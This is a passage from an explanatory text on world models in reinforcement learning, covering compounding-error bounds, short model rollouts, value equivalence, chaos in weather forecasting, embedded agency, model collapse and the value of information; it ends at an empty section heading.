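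This makes it possible to put a limit on compounding error, the build-up of errors along a rollout. At each step, the model adds a new error of at most Δ. The error already present also grows or shrinks by a factor of up to K, which depends on how sensitive the next state is to the current one. After n steps, the total error is at most

Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

K is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The table gives the limit on the error for a model that is off by up to 1 cm per step.

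| K | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 1 m |
| 1.05 | 12.6 cm | 2.1 m | 26 m |

K is below 1 when the robot rolls into a corner, because it ends up in much the same place from slightly different starting points. K is above 1 when the robot clips a chair leg, because a tiny difference in angle can send it off in another direction. The same one-step accuracy may therefore be more than enough in one environment and useless in another.

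### A bound for training in imagination

Asadi and colleagues assumed that the agent knows the true reward. In training in imagination, the agent usually has to learn the reward too, and Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extended the analysis to cover that case. Let f(s, a) be the state that really follows from state s and action a, and r(s, a) the real reward. The model replaces them with learned versions. As before, J(π) is a policy's score in the environment and Ĵ(π) its score in the model, now with no end to the number of steps. Their Lemma 1 gives

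|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + C · ε_dyn

C = γ·L_r·(1 + L_π) / ( (1 − γ)·(1 − γ·L_f·(1 + L_π)) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- ε_rew is the largest error in the predicted reward for any state and action.
- ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one.
- L_f and L_r are Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the reward. They limit how much the next state and the reward can change when the state or action changes slightly.
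- L_π does the same for the policy, by limiting how much the chosen action can change when the state changes.

The product L_f(1 + L_π) serves as K. If the model places the robot slightly out of position, the error affects the next predicted state both directly and through the policy, which may choose a slightly different action. The lemma requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be less than 1, so discounting must reduce the weight of later steps faster than the error can grow.

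The coefficient C can change abruptly. In the next table, γ is 0.9, L_r is 1 and L_π is 0.05. The last column gives the largest one-step error, in metres, that still guarantees a score within one point of the true score, assuming the predicted rewards are exact.

| L_f | γL_f(1 + L_π) | C | Largest permitted one-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 18 | 5.6 cm |
| 1.00 | 0.945 | 172 | 5.8 mm |
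| 1.05 | 0.992 | 1,219 | 0.8 mm |
| 1.06 | 1.002 | none | no guarantee |

Raising L_f from 1.00 to 1.05 makes the required accuracy seven times stricter. At 1.06 the lemma no longer applies, because the sum used in its proof no longer has a finite limit. The lemma then cannot rule out a large error, but the actual error may still be small, so the model may still be useful. Timor and colleagues leave this case open.

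The lemma's other assumptions are also demanding. The environment must be deterministic, and the rollout must start from the true state. Each error is the maximum over all states and actions. The dynamics, reward and policy must be smooth enough to have finite Lipschitz constants, which is often false in an ordinary flat. At the top of a staircase, moving one centimetre can make the difference between the robot staying put and falling a floor. Because L_f is a maximum, one such place is enough to make it enormous. A policy that switches abruptly from driving to vacuuming at some point in the room has no finite L_π.

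Timor and colleagues suggest designing models with low Lipschitz constants, since these tighten the bound. Their proof uses the real environment's constants, but Asadi and colleagues had already shown that a similar argument works for the dynamics with the model's constants. Timor and colleagues caution that a smoother model may be less accurate. For example, a model that turned the staircase into a gentle ramp would have a lower L_f but would badly mispredict the fall.

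They checked the lemma on 525 small simulated systems with known equations. The difference in score was within the bound in every case, as expected of a proven result when its conditions hold. But the bound was usually loose, with a median of about 65 times the actual difference. The median was about 29 times for the 375 standard control problems and about 286 times for the 150 synthetic systems. In a few cases, however, the actual difference was more than 99.9% of the bound. Designers therefore can't treat the bound as a realistic estimate, but they also can't safely assume that the actual difference will be much smaller.

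In another of their experiments, set in a synthetic environment, more data reduced the error in predicted rewards much faster than the error in predicted states. According to the fitted curves, halving the average squared error would take about twice as much data for rewards and roughly 500 times as much for states. The researchers suggest that this is because a reward is a single number, while a state consists of many. In simpler control problems, both errors fell at about the same rate, so the figure of 500 does not apply generally.

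Whether errors are random or systematic also matters. Timor and colleagues prove that, for a standard learning method, random reward errors that average to zero make learning noisier but do not bias it, and more rollouts reduce the noise. An error that consistently favours some actions over others does bias learning, however many rollouts the agent practises on.

### Why many methods use short rollouts

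An agent can also limit compounding error by restarting its rollouts from real states. If K is 1.05 and the model adds up to 1 cm of error per step, a single rollout of 100 steps can end up 26 metres off. Twenty rollouts of five steps, each starting from a recorded state, also give the agent 100 imagined steps, but the error never exceeds about 5.5 cm.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a method called model-based policy optimization (MBPO). The agent acts in the environment and stores the states it visits. It then picks stored states at random, runs the model forward for k steps from each, and uses the results to improve its policy. Sutton's Dyna is the special case in which k is 1.

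Their first analysis assumed that the model's error would grow sharply as the policy moved away from the behaviour in the data. Under that assumption, the best rollout length k was zero, which meant not using the model at all. The researchers then measured how quickly the error grew. Models trained on more data were more accurate on that data and also lost less accuracy when the policy changed. When the measured error was low enough, the bound favoured short rollouts over none.

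"When to Trust Your Model" tested model-based policy optimization (MBPO) on simulated robots in tasks of 1,000 steps. On a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule gradually lengthened the model's rollouts from one step to 15, but one-step rollouts alone gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough to run for 200 steps, yet policies trained on rollouts of that length did worse than those trained on shorter ones. At 500 steps, its predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

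Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation and found little sign of it. On Hopper, a policy's score in the model closely tracked its score in the environment, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real score. Short rollouts probably help because they give a policy few steps in which to depart from the real dynamics. The controller in the Doom experiment, by contrast, could keep exploiting the same error for a whole imagined game.

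Later methods, such as the modified version of MBPO in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), estimate where the model is accurate and adjust the length of rollouts accordingly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that once designers trust a model enough, the training data often contains 5 to 20 times as many imagined steps as real ones. The real steps remain essential because they keep the policy from drifting with the model's errors.

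The required accuracy depends on how often the agent's simulated experience can restart from a real state. A model that is reliable for ten steps can help train a policy that will run for 1,000, provided that real states from throughout those 1,000 steps are available as starting points. In MBPO, the policy keeps collecting new real states as it improves. Dreamer 4 took its starting points from a fixed set of recordings, so it could not add real states from new places the policy reached.

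### Being right about what affects decisions

Another approach is to change what the model has to predict. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that, because the simulation bounds are already tight, improvements must come from the model's training objective. A model trained to predict everything will use some of its limited capacity on details that don't affect the task.

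Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model has to get right. Many planning methods judge a policy by repeating a calculation known as the Bellman update:

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ·v(S′) ]

Here v assigns a value to every state, A is the action that policy π picks in state s, and S′ is the next state. The update gives the expected reward plus the discounted value of S′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy with a value function from those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can then swap one model for the other without changing its plans.

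A value-equivalent model can be wrong about what will happen. Suppose the robot enters the hallway and ends up on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The left is worth 4 points, the middle 5 and the right 6. A model that always predicts the middle is wrong every time, but it gives the correct expected value of 5. If the owners then add a charging station that raises the value of the right to 16, the true expected value becomes 10, but the model still gives 5. The model is no longer good enough for planning, even though the robot moves as it did before.

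Grimm and colleagues also show that training a limited model to predict observed transitions as accurately as possible can lead to wrong values, even when another model of the same size would give exactly the right ones. A model therefore does not need high predictive accuracy to support good decisions.

They argue that this principle explains the success of several earlier systems, including DeepMind's MuZero, which plans with a learned model in board games and Atari games. As Timor and colleagues describe it, MuZero learns to predict dynamics, reward and value together to support planning. Its internal states don't have to correspond to anything a person would recognise on the screen. However, Janner and colleagues note that systems whose predictions need not match real observations lose a source of training information, and so may need more experience.

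### What "complete" can mean

Under value equivalence, a model is complete for a task if adding more detail would not change any decision the agent makes in that task. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that such a model can leave out anything irrelevant to the task.

Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only a perfect model of the environment remains. They also calculate how fast the set shrinks when the rewards are known. In an environment with 10 states and four actions, the transition probabilities have 360 degrees of freedom. With four suitably different policies and five independent value functions, at most 200 remain. With ten independent value functions, none remain, so the model must match the true probabilities exactly.

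But even this perfect model covers only the 10 states that somebody chose to describe. If those states are rooms that can be clean or dirty, the model can predict every change between them correctly without representing any books in the rooms. The mathematics starts from a given list of states, so it cannot establish that the list includes everything in the world.

A model can also leave out whole places. Kearns and Singh designed a learning algorithm that treats a state as known only after the agent has tried every action there many times. Its model replaces all the unknown states with a single state that has no reward and no exit. They prove that either some policy that stays within the known states is nearly as good as the best possible one, or some policy has a significant chance of soon reaching an unknown state. In the first case, the agent can stop exploring before its model is complete,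 although in the worst case the algorithm has to build a complete model.

This kind of gap is easier to manage than the gaps in a value-equivalent model. The robot's map might mark the balcony as unknown, so a planner can avoid it or send the robot to look. The definition of value equivalence does not require a model to record what it has left out, so if the owners ask the cleaning robot to fetch a book, its model may give no sign that it lacks the necessary information.

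### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it a separate one.

Their theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and the agent must see the full state at every step. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions by a fixed rule. A goal might be to reach the kitchen, then vacuum, then return to the dock, or it might offer a choice between two such sequences. The agent's competence is measured by its depth n and its failure rate δ. The depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence it can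 handle. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

From such an agent's choices, an observer can work out an estimate P̂ of each true transition probability P. The error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11, 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. For a rare event with a probability of 0.01, the estimate can be off by 0.015 when n is 101, which is more than the probability itself. Even a very capable agent need not have learned about the unlikely transitions in its environment.

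The proof gives the agent either-or goals. In a simplified version, an observer asks the robot to try the sticky kitchen door ten times. The robot's first action commits it to one of two goals, either having the door open at most six times or having it open more than six times. A competent robot will choose the more likely goal, so the observer can work out how often the door opens by repeating the offer with different numbers in place of six.

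Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. With more training data, the agent could handle longer goals, and the model they recovered from its choices became more accurate. The procedure worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The test doesn't show that the procedure would work on an agent in a large environment that it can only partly observe.

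The theorem also has an exception for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent must know which action is most likely to produce a given result, but it can know this without having learned any transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to produce that result. The theorem requires a model only when an agent pursues goals over several steps.

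An observer may be able to recover information from an agent's behaviour that the agent itself never uses. For example, a robot could follow a huge table that lists the right action for every goal and situation. The robot could satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract accurate probabilities from its choices, but no part of the robot would predict anything or produce a rollout. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but does not show that the agent uses the model to plan or support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

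They make a similar criticism of an older result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which is commonly taken to mean that anything able to control a system must in some sense be a model of it. That theorem treats the controller's policy as the model, so even a controller that always takes the same action could qualify. The newer theorem sets a higher standard, because the recovered model must predict how the environment will change.

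The theorem is therefore a strong argument against Brooks's view that an agent can use the world as its own model, at least for agents with broad, long-term goals. But it does not support the idea that such an agent could do without the world. The agent in the theorem observes the true state before every action, and its competence is judged in the real environment. Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is competent only by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate, so an agent's consistent pursuit of long-term goals does not by itself show that its model of the world is accurate.

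## What prevents a model from becoming complete?

A capable agent may need a world model, but that need does not determine how good the model can become. More data or larger computers can shrink some gaps in the model, but others would remain for any agent that is part of the world it models.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially. An initial error e₀ grows to about e₀ · exp(λt) after a time t, where the growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches whatever size the user can tolerate, which happens at the prediction horizon:

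T = (1/λ) · ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold. That takes about ten doublings, so the forecast is useful for about 20 days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only another 20 days. The bounds on compounding error assumed that the model adds a new error at every step, but here even a perfect model eventually fails because its starting state is slightly wrong.

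The formula still lets the forecast horizon grow without limit as measurements improve. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may impose a limit however good the measurements are, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from storms to the weather of a whole continent, two days to reach storms from the next smaller scale, one day from the scale below that, and so on. However small the original error, it reaches the continent's weather within 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 days. Researchers call this the real butterfly effect, and many expect it to limit forecasts of specific weather to about two weeks.

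Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that limit using GraphCast, a neural network that predicts the weather in six-hour steps. They took 732 starting times in 2020 and adjusted each starting state so that the forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. They reduced the squared error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every forecast. In 61 of the forecasts, tuned over 32 days, predictions of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days.

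No forecaster could have made these predictions at the time, because the method uses later weather to adjust the starting state. The adjustments may also compensate for faults in GraphCast, so Vonich and Hakim tested the same adjusted starting states in another neural network, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced the error four days into the forecast by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather. Some of that difference comes from converting the data between models, but Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments corrected both the starting state and GraphCast's errors. They still think the most natural explanation for the results is that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days.

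*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models lack the real butterfly effect, and traces this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The clearest test used a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast them well, but tiny errors grew too slowly. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the fast error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

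The researchers saw the same trade-off in the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that predicts 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version that predicts one hour at a time. But the one-hour version behaved more like a physical simulation when they slightly disturbed its starting state. It makes 24 predictions for every one the 24-hour version makes, so ordinary compounding error may account for some of the difference in forecast range. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that the one-hour version also produced more small-scale variation than is physically plausible.

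An incomplete model can therefore give better forecasts than a more complete one, because it learns the average effect of the eddies without tracking them. But such a model may misrepresent how uncertain the weather is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) examined four models designed to give a range of possible forecasts, and none of them reproduced the fast initial growth of small differences well.

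Chaos limits in principle how far ahead a model can predict exact events, because no instrument measures a continuous state with perfect precision and small errors grow over time. The length of that limit depends partly on practical factors, and researchers still dispute it for the atmosphere. Chaos limits the prediction of averages less. A model that cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next July may still be right about how often it rains in July.

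### A world bigger than the agent

Even in a world without chaos, an agent may lack the capacity for a complete model. Khurram Javed, then a doctoral student at the University of Alberta, presented this idea in a 2023 talk as the "big world hypothesis". According to the summary by Amii, an Alberta research institute, the hypothesis holds that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data.

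Suppose the cleaning robot works in a hotel with 300 rooms but has memory for detailed maps of only three. If it stops learning, it will have good maps of 1% of the rooms. It can instead have a good map of wherever it is working by overwriting old maps as it moves, but then it has to keep learning even if nothing in the hotel ever changes.

This claim applies to many problems, but some tasks are small enough for an agent to master completely. A small agent can also do well without mastering its world. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh present a theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) that bounds how much worse a learner with limited memory performs in a complex environment than the best unlimited agent. The bound depends on the learner's size and the environment's complexity.

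In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider the more general case of an agent that is part of the world it models. They contrast it with a video game player, who is outside the game and could in principle hold all of it in their head. An agent inside its environment must be smaller than that environment. A memory of n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible states. A world made up of that memory and m other independent bits has 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ, so the memory cannot have a separate state for each state of the world.

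Compression helps when the world is regular. The rules of a universe might fit on a page, and a program can contain a copy of its own code. But an agent can't work out where every particle is now from the rules alone. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is also a problem for Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules some out as evidence arrives. If the agent cannot store a full description of even one possible world, the true world is not in its collection, and the usual guarantees that the agent will converge on the truth no longer hold.

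In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formally model the agent as a small computer running inside a larger one. One of their example environments is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn on or off depending on their eight neighbours. A finite patch of the grid can run an agent, with observations and actions crossing the patch's edge. They prove that the size of the patch limits what the agent can do; a larger patch raises the limit but does not remove it.

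They also prove that some agents in this position must never stop learning. The result concerns agents that seek "interactivity", which is defined as

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future observations and actions, and K(future | past) is the length when the program also receives the agent's past. Interactivity is high when K(future) is large but K(future | past) is small, meaning that the agent's future is complicated but predictable from its past. An agent that tries to maximize a practical version of interactivity does worse than it could if it stops learning. This theorem does not cover agents with ordinary goals. For example, a robot that cleans a small flat for a household with fixed habits might learn all it needs in a month.

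In an accompanying experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. It still faced a limit, because its prediction system had to keep up with behaviour that the agent kept changing. A standard deep network soon failed to produce behaviour it could learn to predict, while a simpler linear network continued to produce such behaviour and improved with more layers.

Size therefore makes a complete model of any world that includes the agent impossible, even in principle. For a particular task, size is a practical limit and often a mild one, since the agent needs only the details that affect its decisions.

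### An agent that predicts its own action

A complete model of the world would also have to predict what the agent will do. Suppose the robot comes to a fork in the hallway, and its model predicts whether it will turn left or right. The robot's policy takes that prediction as input and turns the other way. No prediction can be correct, even though the robot is deterministic and the model may contain its entire program.

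The model still fails if it predicts probabilities. Suppose it predicts a left turn with probability q, and the robot turns left whenever q is below 0.5 and right otherwise. Every value of q is then wrong by at least 0.5. For example, a prediction of 0.3 is wrong by 0.7 because the robot is certain to turn left, and a prediction of 0.8 is wrong by 0.8 because it is certain to turn right.

If the robot's probability of turning left changes continuously with q, rather than abruptly, at least one value of q is a correct prediction, though it may be no more informative than a coin toss. For example, if the robot turns left with probability 1 − q, the correct prediction is q = 0.5.

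Someone who watches the robot and keeps the prediction secret can be right every time. The difficulty arises when the prediction influences the event, and it can occur outside the agent too. If a navigation service tells every driver that a road will be clear, enough of them may take it to cause a jam.

In *Physical limits of inference* (2008), David Wolpert proved that every inference device has at least one fact it cannot infer. He defines an inference device by how someone sets it up, which amounts to asking it a question, and by the yes-or-no answer it gives. The device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about that fact, some setup guarantees the right answer. One fact it cannot infer is the opposite of its own answer, because asking about it amounts to asking, "Will you answer no?" If the device answers yes, the correct answer was no, and if it answers no, the correct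 answer was yes.

The result would hold even in a universe without chaos or quantum physics, and even for a device with unlimited computing power. It shows that no device can infer everything, but it does not show that the facts a device cannot infer are common or important. Another device may well be able to infer them.

Knowing one's own action can also distort a decision. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it is already certain that it will take the $5. To work out what the $10 would bring, it might calculate

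P(outcome | takes $10) = P(outcome and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0

which is undefined. Another version of the agent uses logical proofs. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to a higher payoff than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

That rule can fail because, in standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem, a result about what a system can prove about its own proofs, to show that an agent with enough time will prove a statement like this and take the $5. That choice makes the statement true, and the agent never discovers what would have happened if it had taken the $10. Sutton's agents missed the shortcut in the maze for a similar reason, but an exploration bonus could correct them,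 whereas further thought does not help the proof-based agent.

This failure depends on the agent's design. Most planning programs avoid it by leaving the current decision open, which makes their models deliberately incomplete. The robot runs one rollout in which it turns left and another in which it turns right, and compares the results before its model specifies which turn it will take.

An agent cannot, even in principle, always predict an action that depends on the prediction. This limit gives little reason to expect a robot to make errors about kitchens or crumbs, because they do not react to its predictions.

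### Accurate predictions from the wrong structure

A model may also be wrong because its training data do not reveal how the world works. Quanta Magazine described one such case, the language model that gave directions around Manhattan. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa and colleagues, 2024), the research behind that article, tested models in navigation, game playing and logic puzzles. The models did well on existing tests but were much less coherent on new ones.

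The new tests are based on the idea that two routes ending at the same street corner should allow exactly the same next turns. If the model permits a left turn after one route but not the other, it represents one corner as two. Two routes that end at different corners should allow different journeys, so a model that allows the same journeys after both has merged two places.

The Manhattan models learned from lists of turns, without seeing a map. They nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from one model's routes contained impossible streets, including some that passed over others. Blocking 1% of the streets cut the share of successful trips from nearly 100% to 67%. A model trained on random drives represented the city more coherently than one trained on efficient routes, probably because random drives show what happens after turns that efficient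 routes leave out.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their stars, and it learned to predict the orbits very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law, it should have applied that law to the new task. Instead, the forces it predicted fitted a nonsensical formula, and the formula changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

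Despite these results, the networks may still have learned something general. The orbit test measures what a network can readily reuse after a little more training, and a network could contain useful structure that this training fails to bring out. The orbit model was also adequate for predicting the kind of orbits it had seen, and its weakness appeared when the task changed.

Weather forecasting has a related problem, because a faulty model and a faulty starting state can produce the same forecast error. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) compared two ways of correcting GraphCast's forecasts after the fact: adjusting the starting state and making small changes to the network. Both improved the forecasts by similar amounts, and so did many mixtures of the two. Forecast quality therefore could not show how much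 of the original error came from each source.

They then used Pangu-Weather to check each change to the starting state, accepting it only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, they could change only GraphCast's network. The gap between the two models' average improvements fell from 64% to 10%, while GraphCast's own forecasts remained about as good as before. This suggests that the method had moved corrections for GraphCast's faults out of the starting state and into the network. But both models learned from the same reconstruction of past weather, so they may share errors that this check would miss.

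Limited data are mainly a practical problem. Random drives, blocked streets and a second model can all reveal faults that ordinary prediction scores miss. But if two possible worlds would produce identical data under every test the agent can perform, the agent could not tell which one it is in, even with unlimited data, although the difference would never affect anything it observes.

### What a closed model cannot find out

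A world model is closed if it receives nothing more from the world after training. Practice in such a model can improve the robot's policy, but it adds no new facts about the flat.

Information theory gives a precise version of this claim, called the data-processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, D everything the designers recorded or built into the model, and R the model's rollouts. If the world can influence the rollouts only through D, then

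I(W; R) ≤ I(W; D)

where I(W; R) is the number of bits of information that the rollouts carry about the world. The inequality holds for any model, however large, and for any number of rollouts. It says nothing about how useful those bits are. A timetable already determines the fastest journey between two towns, but the traveller may still need an hour to work it out.

The rules of Go are a complete model of the game because they determine which position follows from each move, and nothing outside the board can change that. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with the rules and learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It needed no facts about Go beyond the rules, only time to explore the consequences of those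 rules. It could explore only some of them, because the board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions.

According to Zidan and colleagues, MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without receiving the rules in advance. Its model was not closed, however, because it played its training games under the real rules and learned from each game what those rules allowed.

A city keeps changing in ways its past does not determine. Imagine a delivery robot with a perfect map of 10,000 street segments, each either open or closed. Every day, each segment has a 0.1% chance of switching. Without new observations, the robot's map will be wrong about roughly 290 segments after 30 days and 2,600 after a year. If the robot's model includes the rate of change, it can estimate these totals correctly, but it can't determine which segments are wrong.

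This limit applies in principle to any closed model, and the remedy is to open the model to new evidence. In the classification by Chu and colleagues, the highest level of world model belongs to systems that collect such evidence and revise the model when its predictions fail. The delivery robot can discover a street closure missing from its model by travelling past it once, but not by running more simulated trips.

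### Models trained on their own output

Running a closed model leaves its contents intact, but training a new model on its output can lose some of them. Suppose the family has an overnight guest on 1% of days, and a model that includes this rate generates 100 days of simulated life in the flat. The chance that no guest appears is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none appears, a second model that learns only from those 100 days, by copying their frequencies, will give guests a probability of zero. So will any later model trained the same way on the second one's output.

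Model collapse is the repeated loss of this kind of information. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Rare content tended to disappear first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the models deteriorated much less.

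Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the usual experiments discard too much data, because each generation's output replaces the data before it. They instead kept all the original data and added each new batch of generated data to it. For linear regression, a simple statistical model, they proved that replacing the data makes the expected error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times the first model's. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first model's, because the added errors shrink like the terms of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models, images and molecules.

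The proof concerns a simple model, and training on the growing collection of data takes more and more computing power. But the proof shows that training on generated data need not cause collapse if the real data remain in the collection. Generated data can even add information when something outside the model checks them. For example, if a person deletes simulated days that could not happen in the flat, the remaining days contain some of that person's knowledge.

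Most training in imagination avoids the problem in another way. It updates the world model only with real experience, as Dyna does, so the model's errors do not become its own training data. Sutton remains wary of simulated experience as a substitute for real experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. They have a commercial interest in that view, since they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

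Keeping the original data prevents a model from forgetting what the world was like when the data was recorded, but that data doesn't cover what has happened since. The delivery robot could keep every real observation from its first month in the city, and a year later its map would still show long-closed streets as open.

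## When would a rational agent stop looking at the world?

A model goes out of date without new evidence, but observations take time and energy, and an agent with a very good model may learn little from each one. Decision theory offers a way to calculate the value of an observation, and so to work out when an agent could reasonably do without it.

### Free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of this result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

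Suppose the cleaning robot is deciding whether to vacuum the kitchen, and its model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the floor being dirty. Removing dirt earns 10 points, and vacuuming loses 4 points whether or not the floor is dirty. If the robot doesn't look first, it should vacuum, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 point.

The robot could read its dust sensor first. As before, the sensor registers dirt in 90% of dirty rooms and 20% of clean ones, so it will register dirt 55% of the time. When it does, the probability of dirt rises to 0.82, and vacuuming gains 4.18 points on average. The other 45% of the time, the probability falls to 0.11, and the robot should leave the floor alone. Looking first is worth 0.55 × 4.18 = 2.3 points on average. That is 1.3 points more than deciding without looking, and this difference is the value of information.

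Good's proof applies the same comparison to any decision. Let E[U(a) | e] be the expected utility of action a after evidence e. Then

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · E[U(a) | e]

On the left side, the agent looks and then picks the best action for what it saw, while on the right it picks one action for every case. The left side can't be smaller, because the best action for each piece of evidence is at least as good as the single action chosen in advance. *Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) compares this to a government that gives each state the tax rates that suit it best, which leaves residents with at least as much total after-tax income as any single set of rates would.

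Looking has no value when no possible evidence would change the agent's action. If the robot's model gave dirt a probability of 0.95, a clean reading would lower it only to 0.70, and vacuuming would still be worthwhile, so the reading would be worth nothing. Greater confidence can reduce the value of a look to zero but never below it, so it gives the agent no reason to refuse a free one.

The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and knows that it will do both. It also assumes that looking takes no time or other resources and doesn't affect whatever the decision depends on. For example, a robot that has to open the kitchen door to look might let the dog in. The guarantee covers only what the agent expects before it looks, since any particular reading can mislead it. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989)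 extends the proof to evidence that is itself uncertain.

Some philosophers think the assumptions fail in ordinary cases. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". Ahmed and Salow's first counterexample is an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions. A viewer who glances at it learns the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can't tell whether it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. The glance therefore always makes the wrong answer, odd or even, seem more likely. If a bet on either costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, a viewer who looks will buy the losing bet, while one who doesn't look will buy neither.

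Good's proof applies only when the possible results of a look exclude one another, so it doesn't cover the clock, where the possible results of a glance overlap. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that their description of the glance is controversial. A robot whose program receives an exact number from its sensor would normally meet Good's requirement, even if the number is a noisy measurement of the room.

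Their other counterexample concerns attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, and Ahmed and Salow show that someone who has both may want to avoid free information about the outcome.

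They propose a weaker principle, that an agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever doing so has no downside. The agent can do this by looking, or by programming a computer to place a bet according to a fact the agent never learns. This principle is close to the test of correction, since both concern whether an agent's behaviour depends on the world.

### When looking has a cost

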